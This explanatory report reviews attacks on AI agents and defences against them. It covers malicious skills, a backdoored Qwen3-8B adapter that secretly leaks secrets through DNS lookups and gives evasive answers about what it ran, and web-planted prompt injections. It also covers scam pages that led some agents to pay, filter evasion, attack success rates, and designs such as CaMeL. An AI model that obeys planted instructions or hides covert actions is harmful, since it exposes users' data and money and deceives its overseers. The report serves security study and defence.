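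The relative importance of the two layers of defence varied between models. When the researchers removed the restrictions in the agent's software, one model carried out 11.3 times as many attacks, while another's rate hardly changed. A company that relies on a model's safety record could therefore lose much of its protection by moving that model to a different agent.

Automatic code scanners caught 90.7 per cent of the malicious skills, but 2.5 per cent got past both the scanners and the models' safety training. Even this small share matters because attackers can publish as many skills as they like. The paper mentions one public marketplace that held more than 631,000 skills and did not require a security review.

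These rates apply only once the agent has loaded the malicious skill. Qu and colleagues did not test how often a user or an agent would choose it from a marketplace, so the chance that a published skill harms a given user is lower than 11.6 to 33.5 per cent, perhaps much lower. After the researchers reported their findings, the developers of the four agents confirmed four security problems, and had fixed two of them when the paper appeared.

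### A malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

An attacker can also exploit the name of a well-known AI product. In autumn 2026 someone published a malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the extension collected information about the computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel. The victim's machine starts this encrypted connection, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections may let it through, and the attacker can use it to get back into the machine.

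Both steps are standard in ordinary malware, and neither requires a model to do anything. Developers usually expect a coding agent's extension to run commands and contact outside servers, so such an extension is a good disguise for malware.

### What a backdoor in the weights is

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine its output. A backdoor in the weights is a learned behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally.

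Companies that run their own models often download the weights from public collections. Until now they have mostly worried about the file format. Files in some older formats can run a program when opened, and in 2024 the security company JFrog reported such malicious files on public sites. Safetensors, a format from 2022, stores only numbers, which prevents an attack during loading, but the numbers may still encode harmful behaviour.

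Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built such an attack at JFrog and described it in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, published in October. They took Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, and trained an adapter for it, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Training took about three hours on a single Apple computer.

The trigger was the presence of a shell tool, which lets a model run commands. If the tool was available on the first turn of a conversation, the model was to output one command that read a secret from its environment and sent it to the attacker, then answer the user's question normally without mentioning the command. The researchers used 1,847 training conversations, some showing the model issuing the command and others showing it leaving the command out because it had no shell tool or the conversation was already under way. The second group taught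 the model when not to act, so a company that tried it as a plain chatbot would have noticed nothing.

### Getting a secret out of a locked container

Companies usually run an agent's commands in a container, an isolated environment with limited network access. To get the secret out of such a container, Haryati and Zychlinski used the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A lookup request passes from server to server until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls, where the owner can read any secret contained in the name. The container never connects to the attacker directly, and many firewalls allow these lookups because little else works without them.

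The researchers cite earlier cases of the same route out of real AI products. Check Point found it in ChatGPT's code-running environment, and Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, found it in a similar Amazon service. Both attacks began with a malicious prompt or program, not with altered weights.

Haryati and Zychlinski tested their model in 45 combinations of five tool-call formats and nine environments, and it behaved as they had intended in all of them. In 25 combinations, the model could reach the network and had a secret to take, and it issued the command each time. In the other 20, the researchers had removed the secret, the network, the lookup program or the shell tool, and the intended behaviour was to fail quietly or do nothing. The original Qwen model never attempted the command in 24 comparable tests.

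The theft also worked in a container whose firewall blocked everything except DNS. The researchers used a fake secret and confirmed the theft by reconstructing the secret from the server's log. When they allowed the container to look up only approved names, no data got out, and the refused lookups left a record that could have alerted an administrator.

The attack was less reliable in a sixth tool-call format that was not in the training data, where the model issued the command in two of nine tests. The command was also the same every time, so security software could easily recognise it once somebody had seen it. An attacker could train the next model to use a different one.

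### Why a prompt filter cannot find it

A prompt filter checks the text sent to a model for instructions that should not be there, but in this attack that text contains none. The model issues the command even if the user asks for help with a recipe and the system prompt is ordinary, because the attacker trained it to do so before the victim downloaded it.

Instructing the model not to run start-up routines of this kind does not reliably help either. Haryati and Zychlinski wrote four system prompts with this instruction and tested each in all five formats. The model issued the command in all 20 tests. When they asked it what it had run, none of its ten replies answered the question.

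The command is still visible, because the model has to output a tool call before any program can run it. A check at that point or a person who has to approve the first command could catch the theft, so the attack relies on the victim having neither.

### What access the attacker needs

Putting a backdoor in a model's weights takes more work than planting an instruction in an email, which requires only the victim's address. The attacker has to train a model, publish it, and make it attractive enough that the victim chooses it over the original. A company that uses a model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's own service is not exposed to this attack, because it never installs weights published by a third party.

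After the download, the attacker needs no access to the victim's prompts, network or accounts, and no flaw in the software. The attack works only if the victim's system runs the model's first tool call without asking for approval, keeps a secret where the command can read it, and makes lookups that reach the public DNS. Haryati and Zychlinski think this combination is common, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

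Their paper also reviews related experiments from 2026. The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 training a model to steal passwords through the Codex coding agent whenever the user's request contained a certain phrase. Another model, SilentCall, began to steal credentials once the date reached a chosen year. All of these are research demonstrations, and none is evidence that criminals have distributed such a model.

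### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to plant a backdoor through training data instead of publishing a model. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples for their own task, and some of those examples may come from other people. An attacker who contributes examples needs less access than one who publishes a finished model, but has less control over the result.

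Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2023 work in which Wan and colleagues demonstrated such poisoning during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Some harmless examples could make a backdoor harder to notice instead of weakening the influence of the poisoned ones. The silent conversations in *Model-as-a-Trojan* contained no theft, but they taught the model when to act and when not to.

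A developer who combines data from several sources should therefore test the model trained on the final mixture, rather than rely on separate tests of each source. That test will still miss a backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

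## How far the record supports a story of escalation

Most of these attacks became public because a researcher looked for a flaw and published it. They show what somebody managed to do to a particular product, which may differ from what attackers usually do. Arranged by date, the attacks look like an escalation, though attackers' usual behavior may not have changed in the same way. In 2022 users made GPT-3 output taunts, and by February 2026 a stranger's issue title had probably led to a tampered release of the Cline CLI.

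Brodt and colleagues made the fullest case for escalation in January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has developed from a way to manipulate a chatbot's answers into a way to deliver malware in several steps, which they call promptware. To measure the change, they adapt the kill chain, Lockheed Martin's 2011 model of the stages of a conventional cyberattack.

### Seven stages, applied to one attack

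The table lists the seven stages and shows how Brodt and colleagues apply them to the calendar invitation that made Gemini open a Zoom call and stream video of the user.

| Stage | What it covers | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | Text in the invitation's title |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its makers trained or told it to refuse | The text gives Gemini a new role as an opener of links |
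| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt has the model find out what data and tools are available | None |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one session | The invitation stays in the calendar until a search returns it |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications, users or devices | Gemini opens Zoom |
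| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the intended harm | Video of the user |

The invitation therefore counts as a five-stage attack. Reconnaissance comes later here than in a conventional attack, where intruders study their target before breaking in. A prompt on a web page may reach an application the attacker knows nothing about, so the attacker has to get details about the application from the model.

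Attackers may skip stages or merge them, and Brodt and colleagues offer the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They still measure how far attacks have developed by the number of stages.

### The count

They coded 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
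| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |

No attack had more than five stages. The paper gives three totals for attacks with four or more stages: at least fifteen in the introduction, at least 21 in the abstract and 22 in the table. Fifteen is also the figure for 2025–26 alone, which may explain the introduction's total. The text gives two five-stage attacks for 2024, but the table gives three. The table's numbers match a tally of the paper's codings of individual cases, so the table is the most reliable of these.

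Brodt and colleagues write that coverage of the kill chain "has increased steadily over time". Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024. After that, the average number of stages per attack rose from 3.75 to 3.95, and the share of attacks with five stages rose from 25 to 29 per cent.

### What such small numbers can show

The share of attacks with four or more stages rose by 13 percentage points between 2024 and 2025–26. If the 22 attacks of that length were distributed at random among the 33 cases from those years, the later period's share would be higher by at least this much about 35 per cent of the time. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 43. Counting one more attack from 2024 as long and one fewer from 2025–26 would make both shares exactly two thirds.

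The difference between 2023 and the later years is larger. If the 22 longer attacks were spread at random among all 36 cases, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the three 2023 cases was among them. But this result depends heavily on how one paper was coded. The table lists the February 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues as a three-stage attack on Bing Chat and plug-ins, and the accompanying text states that no incident from that year involved persistence, command and control or lateral movement. Greshake and colleagues had tried all three on their mock assistants, in separate tests. The table includes attacks on mock systems from 2024, such as the Morris II worm and Prompt Infection. If the 2023 tests on mock assistants were also counted, persistence and command and control would appear in the first year of the record.

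The sample also reflects the work of a few people. Rehberger found or built 12 of the 36 attacks. Nassi, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote three of the studies, and each of those has five stages in the table. Eight of the 21 cases in the last period date from August 2025. Such cases are not independent, so even the wide confidence interval above is too narrow.

All the cases except the Freysa contest are tests by researchers or journalists. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review published the same month, warns that published attacks may be a biased sample and that skilled attackers may never disclose their successes. Researchers have a reason to publish long, novel attacks, but a criminal gains nothing by adding a stage that the theft does not need. A sample of real attacks might therefore contain shorter chains, or some that nobody has thought to test.

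### How the coding affects the result

Several of the codings are open to dispute. The paper defines privilege escalation as getting past a limit on what the model will do, but it applies the term to the automatic mixing of retrieved content in EchoLeak, retrieval without a click in GeminiJack, and an automatic tool call in Rehberger's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. None of these descriptions mentions a refusal that the attacker overcame. Without that stage, the three attacks would drop from four stages to three, and the shares with four or more would be 50 per cent in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2025–26. The coding of persistence is also doubtful, because a malicious email that waits in a mailbox counts but a poisoned web page that waits for a visitor does not.

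Other researchers have described attacks without using stages. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) classifies six public attacks along nine dimensions, each with two categories. One of the six hid an instruction in a skill that the user had accepted. The classification records that the source was trusted and that a person inspecting it would not normally see the instruction. These two facts, which a count of stages leaves out, help explain why such an attack works.

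The number of stages is also a poor guide to severity. Rehberger took control of Devin's machine in three stages, while Prompt Infection, which ran only in a simulation, has four. Brodt and colleagues treat what happens after an attacker gains code execution as conventional malware, outside the prompt layer. By that standard, much of the Cline compromise would also fall outside the prompt layer, including the poisoned cache and the stolen token, even though those steps put software on other people's computers.

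### New permissions and longer attacks

Products changed over the same years. ChatGPT had no memory feature in 2023, so nobody could have planted a false memory in it. Coding assistants, many of which can run programs, account for seven of the 21 cases in 2025–26 and none of the earlier ones. The paper connects the change in targets and outcomes to the products' new permissions.

Users are more exposed as a result, whether or not attackers have become more skilful. But the stage counts cannot separate the effect of attackers' skill from that of changes in the products. To do that, researchers would have to test each year's attacks on the same set of products, or the same attacks on each year's products.

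The record does support the narrower claim that researchers have demonstrated new kinds of attack since 2022. A single working demonstration proves that an attack is possible, even if it is unrepresentative. By the end of 2025, researchers had used injected text to run programs through GitHub Copilot, operate household devices through Gemini and send ChatGPT new instructions from a web page. No known attack on a commercial product in 2022 did any of these things. Demonstrations have continued since the paper's sample ended. Constantin counts four research teams that broke AI agents in ten days of July 2026.

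Brodt and colleagues call persistence and lateral movement "standard components of promptware campaigns", but only eight of the 21 most recent attacks in their sample involved lateral movement. The word "campaign" also implies an attacker with real targets, and almost none of the cases involved such an attacker.

### Demonstrated, attempted and harmful attacks

An attack is demonstrated when somebody makes it work in a test, attempted when somebody uses it against others without permission, and harmful when a victim loses data, money or control of a system. A count of planted instructions does not measure how many attacks succeeded, because an instruction on a web page has no effect until an agent reads the page, and even then the model may ignore it or lack the tools to carry it out.

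*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) counted instructions planted on the public web. It covered about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). A search for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, reviewing similar pages together, and kept only text meant as an instruction to an AI system.

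That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers found another 3,312 by searching for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. Because those searches returned only pages containing the phrases, they add examples but don't measure how common injections are. The table gives the aims of all 15,387 injections, and an injection can have more than one.

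| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the system from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to extract data targeted only the system prompt. The most common disruption made the system produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. Another 157 injections contained commands, including some to delete files or database tables.

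Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive looks like self-defence. Trying to spoil an automated copier's output is very different from stealing mail through an assistant. Site operators had placed about 80 per cent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Disruption appeared on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and content protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts had both.

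The search could miss text in other languages, disguised instructions, pages behind a login and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. It would also have missed the EchoLeak email, which addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI. The figures are therefore a minimum and probably least complete for the most careful attackers.

### Is planted text becoming more common?

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Among the copies they could retrieve, 93 per cent of those from three months earlier already contained an injection, as did 77 per cent of those from six months earlier and 66 per cent of those from a year earlier. Many injections therefore last a long time, but these figures do not show growth, because they leave out every page whose injection was removed before October 2025. Such removal may be common. When the researchers revisited the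 pages with injections in ordinary HTML elements in January 2026, about a third of those injections had gone.

In a post of 23 April 2026, Google described a search of several monthly Common Crawl snapshots for known phrases. Its researchers used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. A malicious category, which covered data theft and destruction, grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

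Google did not publish the counts behind the 32 per cent increase. A rise from 25 cases to 33 and one from 2,500 to 3,300 are both 32 per cent, but the smaller rise could easily be chance. Each snapshot also contains a different selection of pages, and one operator can add the same text to hundreds of them. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, a single template accounted for 1,463 pages on two hosts. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a trend among attackers.

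Google found only a few injections that attempted data theft, mostly by website authors who seemed to be experimenting, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's post and a report by the security company Forcepoint, was more dramatic, describing the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps.

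### Scams and tools for sale

Some planted text is plainly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known attempt of this kind.

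In July 2026 Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two further campaigns. In one, a website posed as documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told agents they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and the site supplied a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. The people behind it had ten projects on GitHub that linked to similar sites. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to rank the fake site first.

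Criminals have also begun to sell tools for such attacks. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Underhill (2026) drew on Proofpoint's research in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, published in August.

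Several of these methods resemble published research. Goodside hid off-white text on a white background in 2023, and Nassi and colleagues published their calendar attack in August 2025. The advertisements are therefore some evidence that techniques are passing from researchers to criminals, but they do not show that anyone bought the tools or that the tools work. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDF files, because of where the seller's tool put it.

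### What happens when a model reads the text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would obey the injections. They chose 100 different injections at random from those they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 3.9 per cent, when the researchers had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as its position in a comment or an invisible element. Small models obeyed in 8 per cent of the plain-text runs.

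The rate was 0.2 per cent when the models received the web server's full response, but a quarter of those runs ended in an error, usually because the input was too long. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore a failure to process the page. In six runs, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These models could only write a summary, but Zscaler gave its test agent tools for browsing and paying. The agent had no spending limit, though no real money was involved. Zscaler ran it on the fake documentation site with 26 models, and four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The fake DeBank site was less successful. No model accepted it as genuine when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when other web sources were present, and Claude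 Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake site was the only source.

Four models in 26 is a much higher rate than 1.6 per cent of runs, although the tests are too different to compare directly. The wording of the attacks may partly explain the difference. Most of the injections from the web crawl were plain instructions to drop the task, whereas the payment scam presented the purchase as a step in completing it. Khan's test on Cline's agent had also presented installing a package as part of the task, and Claude installed it every time.

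### Harm done

Zscaler measured how real websites affected its own test agent, though it describes the results as "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency address on the payment site had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested, so Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the address before. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it.

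The evidence from the advertising scam is similar. Unit 42 writes that attackers are now using web-based injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack deceived a working advertisement checker. It rates an attack's severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed. An instruction to destroy a database is therefore rated critical even if no agent ever reads it.

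Few of the 36 cases in the promptware paper involved a loss. The clearest is the $47,000 that Freysa paid out, in a contest whose organisers had invited the attack. The bibliography also links hidden text in ChatGPT's search results to a cryptocurrency theft, but the paper gives no details and codes that case only as manipulated output. Outside the 36 cases, Brodt and colleagues cite the loss of 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, by the cryptocurrency agent AIXBT in March 2025. The headline of one of their two sources says that someone scammed the agent into sending the money, but the other source attributes the loss to unauthorised access to a dashboard, which would make it an ordinary intrusion.

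The Cline release is better evidence of harm to outsiders because it put unwanted software on other people's computers. The injected title probably played a role, but this has not been proven. The mass thefts through Drift, Trivy and LiteLLM did far more damage, but they relied on stolen credentials.

Some thefts through prompt injection may have gone unnoticed, since an attack like ShadowLeak might leave the victim's employer with no record of it. A company that discovered such a theft might keep it private. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore limited reassurance, though it is hard to reconcile with criminals already using these attacks routinely and on a large scale.

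Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little incentive to change their methods because deceiving people still works well, but it expects more of them to target AI systems as companies use more of these systems. Google also expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and criminals can use their own agents to reduce the cost of an attack.

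## Defences from 2022 to late 2026

The early defences against prompt injection all tried to make the model ignore planted text. Developers marked outside content, filtered it and relied on models trained to resist planted instructions. These measures work far better in 2026 than they did in 2022, but some attacks still get through, so researchers have increasingly turned to designs that limit what a misled model can do.

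Model makers have moved in the same direction. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that in March 2026 OpenAI compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which attackers deceive a company's employees. Companies that train staff to recognise fraud usually also limit how much money each employee can send, in case the training fails. OpenAI acknowledged that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before they triggered its countermeasures.

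### Marking outside text

The simplest defence is to show the model which text came from outside. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, describe a method called Spotlighting, which surrounds untrusted text with delimiters or encodes it. For example, an application might put an unusual character between the words of an email. The system prompt then tells the model to read any text containing this character but never to follow instructions in it.

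Marking needs no change to the model and adds little to the cost of a request. However, the marks are just more text in the context window and help only if the model gives them enough weight, so results have varied. In the Silent Egress experiment, tagging web content as untrusted did nothing on its own, whereas Lee and Tiwari stopped all their handwritten attacks on a team of agents by combining labels with a special symbol.

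### Filters and the problem of rare attacks

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads outside text before the main model does. It scores how closely each passage resembles an injection, and the application blocks or removes passages that score above a threshold. Developers can add a filter to any product without retraining the main model.

Attackers can get past a filter by changing the wording. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which digits replaced some of the letters in an injected instruction. The altered text evaded commercial filters, including Microsoft's and Meta's, at rates of up to 100 per cent, and the model behind the filter still understood and obeyed it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that got past a published detector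 with a passage that read like office policy and had no wording that marked it as an attack. The passage described a procedure for new colleagues that required collecting the messages from every Slack channel and sending them to an outside address for an audit.

Defences of almost every kind do worse against attackers who know how they work and adapt.

Even a very accurate filter has a second problem, which comes from how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of 10 million documents are malicious. The filter detects 99 per cent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones:

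`attacks caught = 100 × 0.99 = 99`

`false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000`

Only about one in a hundred alarms is then real. Reviewing them at one minute each would take one person more than four working weeks, and the reviewer may stop reading carefully after several hundred false alarms. Real attacks can be much rarer than in this example. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack in about 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, the same filter would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each attack present.

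An application can avoid the review by dropping every flagged document automatically. Its users then lose 10,000 harmless documents, or one in a thousand. That may be acceptable for a web search but is harder to accept for a company's incoming mail. Articles and bug reports about prompt injection would be dropped more often than other documents, because they contain the phrases a filter flags.

### Training models to rank their sources

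Some defences train the model itself to distinguish instructions from data. Wen and colleagues describe two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, which divide each training example into one slot for the user's instruction and another for data. Some examples contain an instruction in the data slot, and training rewards answers that ignore it. Both methods require adjusting the model's weights, which most customers of commercial models cannot do, though He and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service.

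The large companies train their models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system text, user text and tool output. OpenAI now generates much of the training material automatically, using an attacking model called GPT-Red to write injections. It trains its new models to resist these injections while still completing legitimate tasks. Completing legitimate tasks is the difficult part, because a model that ignored every instruction in a document would resist all injections but could not follow an installation guide when a user asked it to.

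Once training is finished, it adds little overhead for the user, since the model needs no extra steps to answer a request. Its effect is also the easiest to track over time, because companies publish test results with each new model.

### What the system cards report

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differed widely in how they reported prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. VentureBeat compared their publications and found that Anthropic covered four settings for Claude Opus 4.8 (tool use, coding, computer control and web browsing) and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts in three of them. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against connected services, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models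 had nearly reached its maximum score.

The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The figures for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, come from the model's card as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). Those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

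| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, extended thinking, no added safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
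| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated indirect injections | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions | Average per query | 0.01% |

The setting affects the result as much as the model does. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it controlled a screen. A company relying only on the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk of letting the same model operate a browser. OpenAI's models show a smaller gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content than when a user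 typed them, and the same is true of Astra.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker who sends one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

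If attempts were independent, a success rate of 4.7 per cent per attempt against Opus 4.5 would mean that attackers succeeded in 38 per cent of cases within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100. Gray Swan measured 34 and 63 per cent, which are below these predictions but closer to them than to the single-attempt rate. The measured rates are probably lower because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so a hundred attempts at a hard one may all fail.

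Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. If the attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them would have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 98 per cent at the earlier rate. With 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would rise to 88 per cent. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

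Anthropic's models have improved too. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 in every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting instructions injected through third-party text and refusing a user's harmful requests are separate abilities, and a gain in one is little evidence of a gain in the other.

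None of these figures gives the risk for a particular product, because the tests differ in attacker, task and safeguards at once. A better comparison would change one condition at a time, as *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) did for 14 models in October.

### Can anyone remove the flaw from the model?

Security researchers disagree about whether training can ever fully protect models from these attacks. David C thinks it cannot, because models process instructions and data in the same way. He and colleagues add that a model learns from examples of attacks, but people can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a false office policy may look exactly like a genuine one. Wen and colleagues argue that this defence conflicts with the model's purpose, because customers want a model that follows instructions well, and this ability also makes it follow planted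 ones.

Some tasks would remain dangerous even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit. If a stranger adds an item, the agent carries it out because the user told it to do whatever is on the list.

The opposite view rests mainly on falling failure rates. Perez and Ribeiro found in 2022 that more capable models were easier to attack, but the strongest models of 2026 are also among the most resistant, so a model can follow instructions well without following them from everyone. OpenAI describes its instruction-hierarchy test as saturated, meaning Astra has almost no room to improve on it. The weakness also need not be permanent. Ye and colleagues traced successful attacks to models inferring who wrote a passage from its style instead of its label. If training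 gave the label more weight, it would reduce this cause as well as the success of familiar attacks.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Nobody can test a model on every possible text, so no test score can guarantee that an attack will fail, whereas code that blocks email to addresses outside the company will block it however the model behaves. A failure rate of 0.21 per cent may be low enough for a chatbot that can only summarise a page, but it is too high for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages and holds a token for publishing software, because a single successful attack could reach everyone who installs that software. The test results indicate that known kinds of attack succeed much less often than before, but so far they do not justify treating any model as immune.

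### Two models instead of one

In April 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, designed to keep an assistant under control even if its model follows any instructions in the text it reads. A privileged model can use tools and receives the user's request, but never any outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary program code passes material between them.

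When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the program stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which the quarantined model writes and the program stores as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model has the program display `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model never receives any of the email's text, so an instruction planted in the email cannot make it call a tool.

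The planted instruction can still change the values that the quarantined model returns. If the user asks the assistant to reply to the address given in a message, the quarantined model looks for that address, and an attacker's text may cause it to return a different one. The privileged model then sends the intended reply to the wrong person.

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside material, and the application accepts no others. He et al. distinguish between control-flow attacks, which add a tool call the task doesn't need, and data-flow attacks, which alter the details of a call it does need. A fixed plan blocks control-flow attacks but does not by itself stop data-flow attacks, such as changing the recipient of an email that the agent was always going to send.

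Fixed plans also make an agent less useful, because many tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way. Wen and colleagues describe two systems that let the plan change during the task. IPIGuard draws up a graph of calls in advance and allows additions only if they read information without changing anything. DRIFT allows new calls after a separate check.

### One mail request through CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025 to close a gap in how Dual LLM protects data. CaMeL keeps the two models separate and also records where every value came from and who may see it. For example, a sales manager might type, "Send Priya the contract she asked for in her last email." Priya is a customer, and her email quotes a stranger's text that tells assistants to send the company's price list to an outside address.

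1. The privileged model receives only the manager's sentence. It writes a short program that finds Priya's last email, has someone extract the name of the contract, fetches that file and sends it to the address for Priya in the manager's contacts.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the email. The quarantined model reads it and returns the name of a file. The stranger's text cannot add another message or another recipient, since the program is already complete, but it might make the quarantined model return the name of the price list.
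3. The interpreter labels the file name as coming from Priya's email. It labels the file itself with the people who are allowed to read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy. If the file is Priya's contract, she may read it, and the email goes out. If it is the price list, which only staff may read, the interpreter stops and asks the manager.

Even if an injection completely deceives the quarantined model in this example, the system does not send the price list without the manager's approval. The protection depends on ordinary code and correct labels, which a cleverer injection does not change.

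CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. In later tests by He and colleagues, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed about 20 per cent less of the work than an undefended agent and used about five times as many tokens. Different models and settings may explain why the two results differ. Kashyap and colleagues add that a company cannot add CaMeL to an existing agent without rebuilding the software that runs its tool calls.

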